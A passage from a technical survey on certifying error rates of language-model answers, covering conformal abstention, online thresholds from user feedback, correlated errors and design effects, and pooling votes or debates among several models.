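On the 16 transfers, the monitor certified no threshold, so it released no answers and therefore stayed within the target. It did release answers where the target was achievable. On a task of extracting fields from documents, it withheld the first 212 of Qwen2.5-14B's 600 outputs and released the other 388, none of which had errors. In a transfer from news to social media with a 40% target, it let Ministral 8B answer 56% of cases and stayed within the target.

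With delta set to 0.1, the formula gives exactly the 212 withheld outputs. But Kotte describes dividing delta among the thresholds, which would have made the wait longer, so the run seems to have left out that correction.

The monitor doesn't protect the next answer either. Suppose 20 of the first 1,000 answers above a threshold are wrong, and the model then starts getting everything wrong. The system gives about 40 more wrong answers before the limit passes 10%.

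Kotte argues that no procedure can keep the error among answers below a target at all times if it learns outcomes only for the answers it gives. In the proof, an adversary makes the first answer wrong, so the error among answers is 100%. However, the proof doesn't depend on the feedback being missing. The same adversary would defeat the monitor by making every withheld answer right until the monitor released one, then making that one wrong. The monitor's guarantee still holds because it concerns a different quantity, the average expected error of all answers above a threshold, including withheld ones. Feedback on refused questions is still useful because it lets the operator learn that a threshold is safe without testing it on users.

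The six scores in these experiments used token probabilities, agreement among samples, or the variety of sampled answers, not stated confidence. The counts of 14 and 16 therefore don't show how well a threshold on stated confidence would do. The closest evidence remains Shen's transfer from science questions to TruthfulQA, where all five models missed the target. The minimum share of refusals does apply to stated confidence, because it holds for any score. The online identity also applies, but it still doesn't limit error among answers.

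### Refusing unfamiliar questions

A system can try to recognise questions that the calibration set doesn't cover, instead of adjusting the threshold. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *SConU* with a significance test on the model's uncertainty. They were responding to failures on MMLU-Pro, where prediction sets for Llama 3.1 8B missed the right answer much more often than allowed when calibration and test questions came from different subjects.

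The method measures how varied the model's possible answers to a question are, using predictive entropy. It then computes

p = (1 + number of calibration questions at least as uncertain) / (N + 1).

If 5 of 300 calibration questions are at least as uncertain as the new one, the p-value is 6/301, or about 2%. At a 5% significance level, the system declines to answer. A stricter version counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set, built from the other calibration questions, contains the right answer. For the questions that pass, the method guarantees the usual coverage of prediction sets.

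That promise assumes that the questions left after screening are exchangeable with the calibration questions. The test can't establish this because it measures only uncertainty. If the model is confidently wrong about a new subject, its uncertainty is low and the questions pass. A screen based on stated confidence would have the same problem with a model that writes "95" on everything, because its scores on new questions would match its calibration scores. A question can also pass because one observation is weak evidence of a difference.

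Wang and colleagues also report excess misses within a single subject and attribute them to unusual questions. If their 100 trials split each subject at random, calibration and test questions were exchangeable by construction, and unusual questions can't raise the average miss rate above its limit. A more likely cause is the removal of calibration questions for which no sampled answer was right, a practice they criticise in earlier methods. The remaining calibration questions are then easier than the test questions. Keeping all the questions limits how low the guaranteed miss rate can be. If the samples contain no right answer for 45 of 300 calibration questions, that minimum is about 15% for any prediction set built from such samples.

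### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Most deployed systems get feedback only on whether users liked the answers they received. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) sets thresholds from this partial feedback and targets the error rate among the answers given instead of joint error.

The ExAUL method keeps a weight for each threshold on a fixed list and draws one at random for each question, favouring those that have done well. It uses each piece of feedback for many thresholds at once. If the system gives an answer with a confidence of 0.92 and the user marks it wrong, the system would have given the same wrong answer under every threshold up to 0.92, so the method penalises them all. If the system abstains, it would also have abstained under every threshold above the answer's confidence.

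The promise concerns excess errors, V, the number of wrong answers minus α times the number of answers given. The method minimises a loss that penalises an abstention by 1 and an excess error by λ (here a weight, not a threshold). Its *regret* is the difference between its total loss and that of the best single threshold in hindsight. One threshold on the list refuses everything, and comparing the method with that threshold gives

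V ≤ (number of answers + (1 + λ) × regret) / λ.

Regret grows in proportion to √T over T questions. If λ is set to √T, excess errors also grow no faster than √T, so their share of all questions approaches zero as T increases.

The excess errors may still be a large share of the answers. Suppose there are T = 10,000 questions and 21 thresholds, and regret is √(T ln 21), or about 174. If the system answers 5,000 questions, the bound allows about 226 excess errors, or 4.5 percentage points above the target. If it answers only 500, the bound allows 36 points above the target. As with the method of Gibbs and Candès, the guarantee does not apply to any particular answer.

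The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows the whole history chooses the questions, provided the adversary can't see the threshold drawn for the current question. As with any other checker, a false answer counts as right if users approve of it. Stated confidence scores must stay below 1, so the operator has to rescale a stated confidence of 100 or add a threshold above it. Otherwise no threshold rules out every answer, and the proof fails.

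Lee and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 on factual questions and simulated dialogues, under stable, shifting and adversarial conditions. They report that it controlled error among answers while still answering a competitive share of questions.

### Thresholds in deployed systems

A search of research preprints found no audit that compares the error rate a threshold was certified for with its actual error rate in a deployed system. The search didn't cover company reports or news, so one may exist.

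*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) presents the design closest to a deployed one, for financial documents. A model reads values from a page and states its confidence in each. A second model combines that confidence with checks on the value's position and content, and *Learn then Test* sets the threshold for approving a value without human review, with a bound for each type of field. Stated confidence is therefore only one input to the certified score. A new document layout or an update to the reading model would require a new certificate.

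Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes a check before deployment that needs 50 to 100 human judgements. The system answers each of n questions several times, and a person judges whether the most frequent answer to each is right. The "reliability level" is the number of right answers divided by n + 1, so 47 right out of 50 gives 92.2%. This estimate is slightly cautious on average, but the estimate from a single batch can easily be too high. The exact 95% lower limit on accuracy for this batch is about 85%. The tests used benchmarks and agreement among samples, so they provide no field evidence about stated confidence.

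An operator can audit the threshold by marking 200 randomly chosen accepted answers each month. For a 10% error target, 28 errors is a reasonable alarm level, because a true error rate of 10% would produce 28 or more errors in fewer than 5% of months. At a true error rate of 15%, the alarm would go off in about two months out of three. A system with an error rate of exactly 10% would still set off at least one false alarm in about four years out of ten, so an operator who audits every month should use a stricter alarm level or an anytime-valid limit.

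## Calculations on errors correlated between questions

The exact binomial certificate assumes independent errors, and grouped questions often violate this assumption. A program may write forty questions from one template, or a lawyer may write ten about one contract, and a model that misreads the template or the contract will get many of them wrong. A false belief can also correlate errors. A model with an outdated tax threshold will get every question that depends on the threshold wrong, probably with similar stated confidence.

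But a shared cause doesn't always make errors dependent. If 2% of questions involve the tax threshold and the operator draws every question independently, the false belief adds about two percentage points to the error rate, and the binomial calculation is still exact. The errors become dependent when these questions arrive together, for example when a budget speech prompts hundreds of users to ask about the threshold on the same day.

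When the calibration set contains groups of questions with correlated errors, the choice of threshold is less reliable. Such groups among future questions make errors come in bursts, even if the threshold is right.

### Fifty groups of ten

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works out the extreme case in which questions fall into independent groups and all questions in a group have the same score. Suppose an operator has 500 calibration questions and wants prediction sets with 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction uses the 451st smallest misfit score as its threshold. If the questions form 50 groups of ten, and each group shares one score, the sorted list has only 50 distinct values, and its 451st entry is the 46th of these. An operator with one question from each group would also use the 46th of 50 values, so the other 450 questions add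 no information.

The true coverage varies from one calibration set to another. It follows a beta distribution, with parameters 451 and 50 for independent questions and 46 and 5 for the groups:

| | 500 independent questions | 50 groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Chance that coverage is below 85% | under 0.1% | 11% |

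The conformal guarantee applies only to average coverage, which hardly changes. But in the grouped case, about one calibration set in nine gives coverage below 85%.

When the scores in a group are similar but not identical, the average can fall slightly below the target because the calibration questions and the new question are no longer exchangeable. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) calculated a drop of 0.3 percentage points for one model of 50 groups of four.

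### The design effect

Let ρ be the correlation between errors on two questions from the same group. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two answers are always both right or both wrong. If the error rate is 10% and ρ is 0.3, then when one answer in a group is wrong, each of the others has a probability of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37%, of being wrong too.

If p is the error rate, the number of errors in a group of m has a variance made up of m individual variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). The total is

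m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, a standard tool in survey statistics. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies it to language models that classify several texts by the same person. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would give the same variance. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 500 questions have an effective sample size of about 135.

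The binomial certificate leaves out this factor, so its failure probability can exceed the stated delta. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance accepts 500 calibration answers in 50 groups of ten. For a 10% target and a delta of 0.05, the certificate allows up to 38 errors. If the true error rate is 10% and the answers are independent, about 4% of calibration sets have 38 errors or fewer. With ρ at 0.3, the standard deviation of the count rises from 6.7 to 12.9, and about 19% of calibration sets pass. If all ten answers in a group are always right or wrong together, 25% pass, although the operator still believes that the failure probability is at most 5%.

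Using 135 as the sample size in the binomial formula would reduce the allowance to 7 errors in 135, or about 26 in 500. This is a sensible precaution, but as Noonan points out, the effective size describes variance in large samples, and putting it into a formula for independent data doesn't automatically give a valid guarantee. The operator also has to estimate ρ.

Unequal group sizes reduce the effective sample size further. The m in the formula is then the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of questions, which gives large groups more weight. Suppose the 500 questions consist of 45 groups of 5 and 5 groups of 55. The average group size is still ten, but m is 32.5, and with ρ at 0.3 the questions provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

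The operator gains much more from adding groups than from enlarging them. Doubling the number of groups from 50 to 100 doubles the effective size to 270. Keeping 50 groups and doubling each to twenty questions raises it only to 149, and no group size could raise it above 167 if ρ stayed the same.

For a conformal cut-off, Noonan proves a large-sample version of the same formula, in which ρ measures how strongly two questions from a group tend to fall on the same side of the cut-off. The correlation between the questions' scores can be a misleading substitute for ρ. Suppose questions come in pairs. In half of the pairs the two scores are identical, and in the other half they are mirror images, so that a score in the top 10% goes with one in the bottom 10%. The correlation between the scores is then zero, but both scores are in the top 10% in 5% of pairs, compared with 1% if they were independent.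 For a cut-off at 90%, ρ is therefore 0.44, and the variance of coverage is 44% higher than for independent questions.

### Correlation in language model benchmarks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared two standard errors for the average scores of Anthropic models, one that treats questions as independent and one that allows for groups. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, made a similar comparison, using the widths of confidence intervals, for questions about industrial maintenance. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the effective size:

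| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ratio | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, in ten languages each | 1.88 | about 700 |
| DiagnosticIQ | 5,180 | 118 maintenance rules | 3.2 | about 500 |

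The MGSM ratio implies a ρ of 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example is realistic for close variants of one question. DROP and RACE-H show that a shared passage can matter a lot or very little.

De Silva and colleagues give an effective size of about 130 for DiagnosticIQ, based on a correlation of 0.896 within rules, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. If the correlation were that high, a model would answer nearly all or nearly none of the questions from most rules correctly, and its accuracy would vary between rules with a standard deviation above 0.4. They measured a standard deviation of 0.222, and models scored exactly 0% or 100% on only 7.3% of rules. The 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average accuracy, and that reliability is much higher than the correlation between single questions. The estimate of 500 is more plausible.

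Asking the same question again adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated judgements was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. An operator who samples ten answers to each of 50 marked questions therefore doesn't have the equivalent of 500 marked questions.

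A dataset's effective size can also depend on the cut-off. Noonan scored sentences from news articles with a name-recognition model, drawing whole documents to make samples of about 1,000 sentences. Each sample was worth 217 independent sentences for a cut-off at the median, 485 at the 90th percentile and 621 at the 95th. The benchmark ratios above describe all of a model's answers, so they may be wrong for answers above a strict confidence threshold. An operator needs to measure the correlation among the accepted answers.

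Random splits, a common test of certificates, can hide the problem because they spread each group across both the calibration and test data. Noonan cites a name-recognition system with a 95% target. Its coverage averaged 95.0% when its developer repeatedly reshuffled the calibration and test data together, but was 90.6% on the original test set. Groups are only one possible cause of that gap, but the reshuffled figure is still no evidence of how the system would do on documents it hadn't seen.

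### Calibrating on groups

The simplest remedy is to pick one question at random from each group, which makes the calibration questions independent if the groups are independent of each other. Noonan tried this on 25,028 partial solutions to 500 problems. The spread of coverage was more than four times what independence would give when every partial solution was included, but matched the formula for independent data to within 1% when only one per problem was used.

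Keeping only one question from each group shrinks the sample. With 50 accepted answers, a 10% certificate allows one error, or 2%, compared with 7.6% for 500 independent answers. An operator who hasn't marked the answers yet loses less, because they can choose to mark one question from each of 500 groups. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) gives early conformal methods for grouped data, some of which draw such subsamples once or repeatedly.

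**Whole groups.** Other methods keep all the questions but give each group the same total weight. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, do this for prediction sets:

1. With K calibration groups, give each group a weight of 1/(K + 1) and share it equally among the group's questions.
2. Put the remaining 1/(K + 1) on an infinitely large misfit score, which stands for the new group.
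3. Take the smallest cut-off at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%.

With K = 50 groups of ten, each question has a weight of 1/510, and the cut-off is the 459th smallest score instead of the 451st. Coverage for a question from a new group is then at least 90% on average. If scores from different groups never tie, it is also at most 90% plus 2/(K + 1), or 93.9%. The proof requires the groups to be exchangeable with one another and the questions to be exchangeable within each group.

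Conformal risk control can treat groups the same way. The operator calculates the joint error in each group, adds up the 50 values, adds 1, and divides by 51. To keep the result at or below 10%, the system may accept at most 41 wrong answers among the 500 questions, compared with 49 if the questions were independent.

That is a low price, but the spread of about four points in the extreme case remains. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability costs far more. Noonan gives one for coverage that allows any dependence within groups, with a margin of

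√(ln(1/δ) × Σm² / (2n²)),

where Σm² is the sum of the squared group sizes and n the number of questions. For 50 groups of ten and a delta of 0.05, the margin is 17.3 percentage points. A target of 90% coverage would then require a cut-off above 100%, so the prediction set has to include every option. The operator would need more than 150 groups, however many questions each contained.

Weighting clients equally also changes the guarantee from coverage for the average question to coverage for the average client. The two can differ if a few large clients send most of the questions. In the data on partial solutions, switching from equal weight per solution to equal weight per problem lowered coverage from 89.1% to 84.1%.

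The new question may instead come from a group the operator has already seen, such as a contract with earlier marked questions. The operator can calibrate on that contract alone, but needs at least ten marked questions from it for a useful set at 90% coverage. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines a few observations from the new group with data from other groups.

**Resampling by group.** An operator can estimate how uncertain an error rate is by drawing 50 groups at random from the 50, allowing repeats, recalculating the error rate, and doing this thousands of times. This bootstrap uses every marked answer and needs no estimate of ρ, but its intervals are approximate and can be badly wrong when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) raises the same concern about standard errors that allow for groups, and favours a Bayesian model that lets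 accuracy vary between groups.

### Errors that arrive together

Suppose calibration went perfectly and the true error rate among accepted answers is exactly 10%. A team receives 100 accepted answers a day. If the errors are independent, the daily share of wrong answers has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the team would get more than 20 wrong answers on fewer than one day in a thousand. If errors on the same day have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the variance is multiplied by a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, and the standard deviation rises to 13.7 points.

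This correlation would arise, for example, if about 7% of answers were wrong on nineteen days out of twenty and about 68% on the twentieth. The long-run error rate is 10%, so a certificate for a 10% target is correct, but a team that acts on the answers the same day could suffer serious losses. More answers per day wouldn't make the daily error rate much steadier. With 10,000 a day, its standard deviation would fall to 0.3 percentage points if errors were independent, but only to 13.4 points with the correlation.

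If the operator collected all the calibration questions on one ordinary day, the measured error rate would be about 7% and would not reflect the bad days. The calibration set would contain only one group, no matter how many questions the operator marked.

Lee and colleagues' second method offers some protection against concentrated failures when the data include several outcomes for each case. It limits the average *squared* miss rate. If every case has a miss rate of 10%, the average square is 0.01. If a tenth of the cases always miss and the rest never do, the average miss rate is still 10%, but the average square is 0.10. In their simulations, the method kept miss rates uniformly low, but it produced wider prediction sets where the underlying model was poorly calibrated.

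An operator can also certify a limit on the share of bad days directly, by treating each day as one observation. The operator fixes the threshold and the definition of a bad day in advance, for example as a day with more than 20 wrong answers. The exact binomial limit then applies to days, with the same minimum sample sizes as for single answers. To certify with 95% confidence that at most 10% of days are bad, the operator needs 29 marked days without a bad one, or 2,900 marked answers at 100 a day.

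Conformal risk control also applies, because a stricter threshold can't turn a good day into a bad one. Its guarantee is weaker, but for a 10% target it requires only nine days, none of them bad. Both calculations fail if bad days tend to follow one another. If a faulty update typically lasts a week, the operator has to count weeks instead of days, and the binomial certificate requires 29 weeks of marked answers.

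## Experiments that pool several answers

If a model writes "95" beside most of its answers, an operator might look for a better signal by asking several models each question and accepting an answer only when they agree. How useful their agreement is depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and all three are right on 72.9%, so at most about one unanimous answer in 730 is wrong. If the three models are identical, they always agree, and 10% of their unanimous answers are wrong.

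### How often models share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. On Helm, the average pair matched 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the HuggingFace questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

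Using models from different companies helped only a little. Two models from the same company matched about two percentage points more often on Helm and seven points more often on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

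Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between two Gemini models. The average correlation among all six leading judges was 0.44. If we apply the design effect to judges instead of questions, these six provide as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but mixing the two kinds didn't always give the most accurate majority vote.

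*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared repeated rough numerical estimates from one model with estimates from different models. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Thirty estimates from one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty from different models to about 1.65.

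Different models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated, but these correlations are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

Even an accurate pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often *all* the models are wrong. Suppose three models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each pair has 46 of these in common, a correlation of 0.4. If the 46 questions are the same for every pair, all three models are wrong on 4.6% of questions. If the three sets of 46 don't overlap, the models are never all wrong on the same question, but two of the three are wrong on 138 questions, so a majority vote could make more mistakes than any single model.

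Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures the gap. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. A program marked the answers by matching them to a reference, so faulty references may account for some of the 17.

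A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Unanimous answers that are wrong

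Agreement can replace stated confidence as the score, but it has the same weakness at the top. No threshold on agreement can be stricter than unanimity, so wrong unanimous answers limit a system in the same way as wrong answers marked "100". *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) counted them among sets of eight candidate answers to medical questions. The last column multiplies the other two:

| Questions | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong among these | Joint error |
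|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% | 22.9% |

If an operator accepted only unanimous answers, the error rate among accepted answers would exceed a 10% target on all four sets. The joint error rate would meet the target only on MedQA.

More evidence can expose some of these mistakes. When the models answered again with retrieved documents that contradicted their answer, the majority answer changed for 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. A change is therefore a useful extra signal, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

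Agreement can still rank answers well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can outperform reward models trained to check reasoning step by step. It also examines six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. Two of those answers were right but in an unexpected format. In another case, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole, while the reference answer was per gram.

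### Pooling stated probabilities after a debate

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, combine several models' stated confidence and calibrate the result. Their method, Conformal Social Choice, has five steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each answer a multiple-choice question. Each model writes a probability for every option in its reply.
2. In three further rounds, each model sees a summary of the previous round's reasoning and probabilities, and writes new probabilities.
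3. A program averages the three probabilities for each option. If the models give an option 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, its pooled probability is 0.6.
4. Split conformal prediction turns the pooled probabilities into a prediction set, with a separate cut-off for each subject and round.
5. If the set contains one option, the system acts on it. If it contains several, a person receives them as a shortlist. An empty set goes to a person for full review.

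In the main experiments, the program couldn't read the probabilities in 0.77% of replies, and gave every option the same probability in those cases.

The operator doesn't need to know how strongly the models' errors are correlated, because the calibration treats the whole debate as one source of scores. When all three models agree on a wrong answer to a calibration question, the right option gets a pooled probability near zero and a misfit score near 1. If this happens often, the cut-off rises and the prediction sets grow. For law questions with a 95% coverage target, the cut-off in the last round was 0.997, so an option stayed in the set if its pooled probability was at least 0.3%.

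Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, using half of the 8,312 questions for calibration. They also tested it on two sets of four-option questions, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA Extended (graduate-level science). With a 95% target, coverage was between 93.0% and 97.6% in every round. When they repeated the MMLU-Pro split 20 times, average coverage stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the target.

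The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 MMLU-Pro test questions, and debate led them to a unanimous wrong answer on 469 of these. Including the questions on which the models agreed from the start, 586 (14.6%) of the unanimous answers were wrong. The method flagged 480 of these 586 by returning more than one option.

| Subject | Answer rate | Wrong consensus flagged | Right consensus flagged |
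|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98.2% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 87.2% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 78.8% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Economics | 73.9% | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Psychology | 54.1% | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Engineering | 52.6% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Health | 34.2% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Law | 6.2% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight | | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| LogiQA | 25.7% | 90.8% | 74.2% |
| GPQA Extended | 35.2% | 87.3% | 61.6% |

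(The answer rate is for a system that stops at the first round with a single-answer set. The other columns describe the last round.)

The overall figure is 81.9%, but results differ widely between subjects. In law, the method flagged nearly every unanimous answer, right or wrong, so catching 97.5% of the wrong ones shows little ability to tell them apart. In mathematics, it caught only 4 of the 35 wrong unanimous answers. Those 35 made up 5.2% of the mathematics questions, and a 95% coverage target allows misses on about 5%. The physics and chemistry results are better evidence that the pooled probabilities can distinguish wrong unanimous answers from right ones.

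The conformal step adds the coverage guarantee and the shortlist, but catching the errors doesn't depend on it. A simple rule that accepts answers with a pooled probability of at least 0.95 and flags the rest caught 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers, though it also flagged 26.8% of the right ones.

Coverage doesn't limit the error rate among answers, so the operator needs a separate bound, which can be calculated from the same experiment. In the last round, about 2,445 unanimous answers had a single-answer set, and 106 of them (4.3%) were wrong. Because the cut-offs came from the other half of the data, the exact binomial upper limit applies. It is about 5.1% for the same mix of subjects.

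The coverage guarantee also holds only for a round chosen in advance. A system that stops at the first single-answer set has up to four chances to act on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues report that 90.0% to 96.8% of the MMLU-Pro answers settled before the last round were right, depending on the subject, but they claim no guarantee for this rule. An operator could get a guarantee by dividing the 5% error allowance among the four rounds, which requires 98.75% coverage in each, but the system would then leave many more questions unanswered. With a 99% target, it answered 65% of the mathematics questions but at most 21% in any other subject.

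### Shared errors that appear after calibration

Calibration accounts only for the shared errors that occur in the calibration data. Suppose three models, each 90% accurate, agree on the right answer to 75% of calibration questions and on the same wrong answer to 2%. The error rate among unanimous answers is then 2/77, or 2.6%. If the providers later rebuild all three on the same underlying model, the three may agree on everything, which would raise the error rate among unanimous answers to 10%. Each model is still 90% accurate, so an operator who checks them separately would not notice the change. To detect it, the operator has to keep marking a sample of the unanimous answers.

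Correlation can also arise because models read one another's answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* found that, after calibration on models answering alone, coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the models saw unanimous wrong answers from other models. Wang and colleagues calibrate on debates between models, which accounts for the models' usual influence on each other but not for later changes in it.

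### Votes among one model's solutions

Gu and colleagues have a single model write 16 solutions to each problem. A program groups the solutions by final answer, and the largest group's share of the votes becomes the confidence score. The votes can count equally or be weighted using a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or the probability of the solution's text. None of these weights is the model's own stated confidence. Conformal risk control then uses 200 marked questions to set the threshold for joint error.

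These are results for four of the small open models and benchmarks they tested, with reward-model weights and a 10% target for joint error:

| Questions | Model | Joint error | Answer rate | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | R1-Qwen-1.5B | 9.4% | 95% | 9.9% |
| MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 75% | 12.8% |
| MATH-Hard | Qwen3-8B | 9.4% | 55% | 16.8% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-1.7B | about 8% | 25% | 32.1% |

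Joint error meets the target in every row, but nearly a third of the accepted answers on HotpotQA are wrong. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and vote shares only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones on them.

When four solutions get equal votes, the largest share can only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so many questions tie, much as they do when models state confidence in round numbers. On GSM8K with a 5% target, R1-Qwen-1.5B answered 34% of questions with a joint error of 1.9%, because the next lower threshold would usually have let through too many errors. When the votes were weighted by a reward model, the score took 881 different values, and the system answered 62% of questions with a joint error of 4.1%. The weights also carry information about the quality of each solution. With 16 solutions and thresholds set afterwards to give both methods a joint error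 of about 5%, weighted votes still answered 84% of questions, and equal votes answered 70%.

Weighting the solutions can't help when they all agree. On 35 of 1,300 MATH questions, Qwen3-14B gave 16 matching answers that the grader marked wrong. A calibration set of 200 contains about five such questions on average, but a 2% target allows only three errors. As a result, the system refused every question in 90% of the random splits. At least 24 of the 35 answers were right, but the grader had rejected them for reasons such as being written as −1/4 instead of −0.25. Grading those answers correctly would reduce the share of unanimous errors from 2.7% to less than 0.9%.

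Answers can also agree because of a technical fault. Many of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to MATH problems reached the length limit before finishing, and the program took the last number in the text as the answer. For 37% of the wrong answers the system accepted, most of the winning votes came from unfinished solutions that happened to end on the same number.

**Other datasets.** Thresholds set on easy questions missed the error target on harder ones when the model's accuracy differed greatly between the two. When thresholds were set on GSM8K for a 10% target, joint error on MATH was 26% for R1-Qwen-1.5B and 41% for Gemma-4-E4B. It was 7% for Qwen3-1.7B, which was about equally accurate on both datasets. When Gemma's threshold was instead set on MATH, it was so strict that the system answered only 9% of GSM8K questions. Recalibrating on 25 marked MATH questions lowered average joint error to 8%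 for R1-Qwen-1.5B and 6% for Gemma, with answer rates of 41% and 19%.
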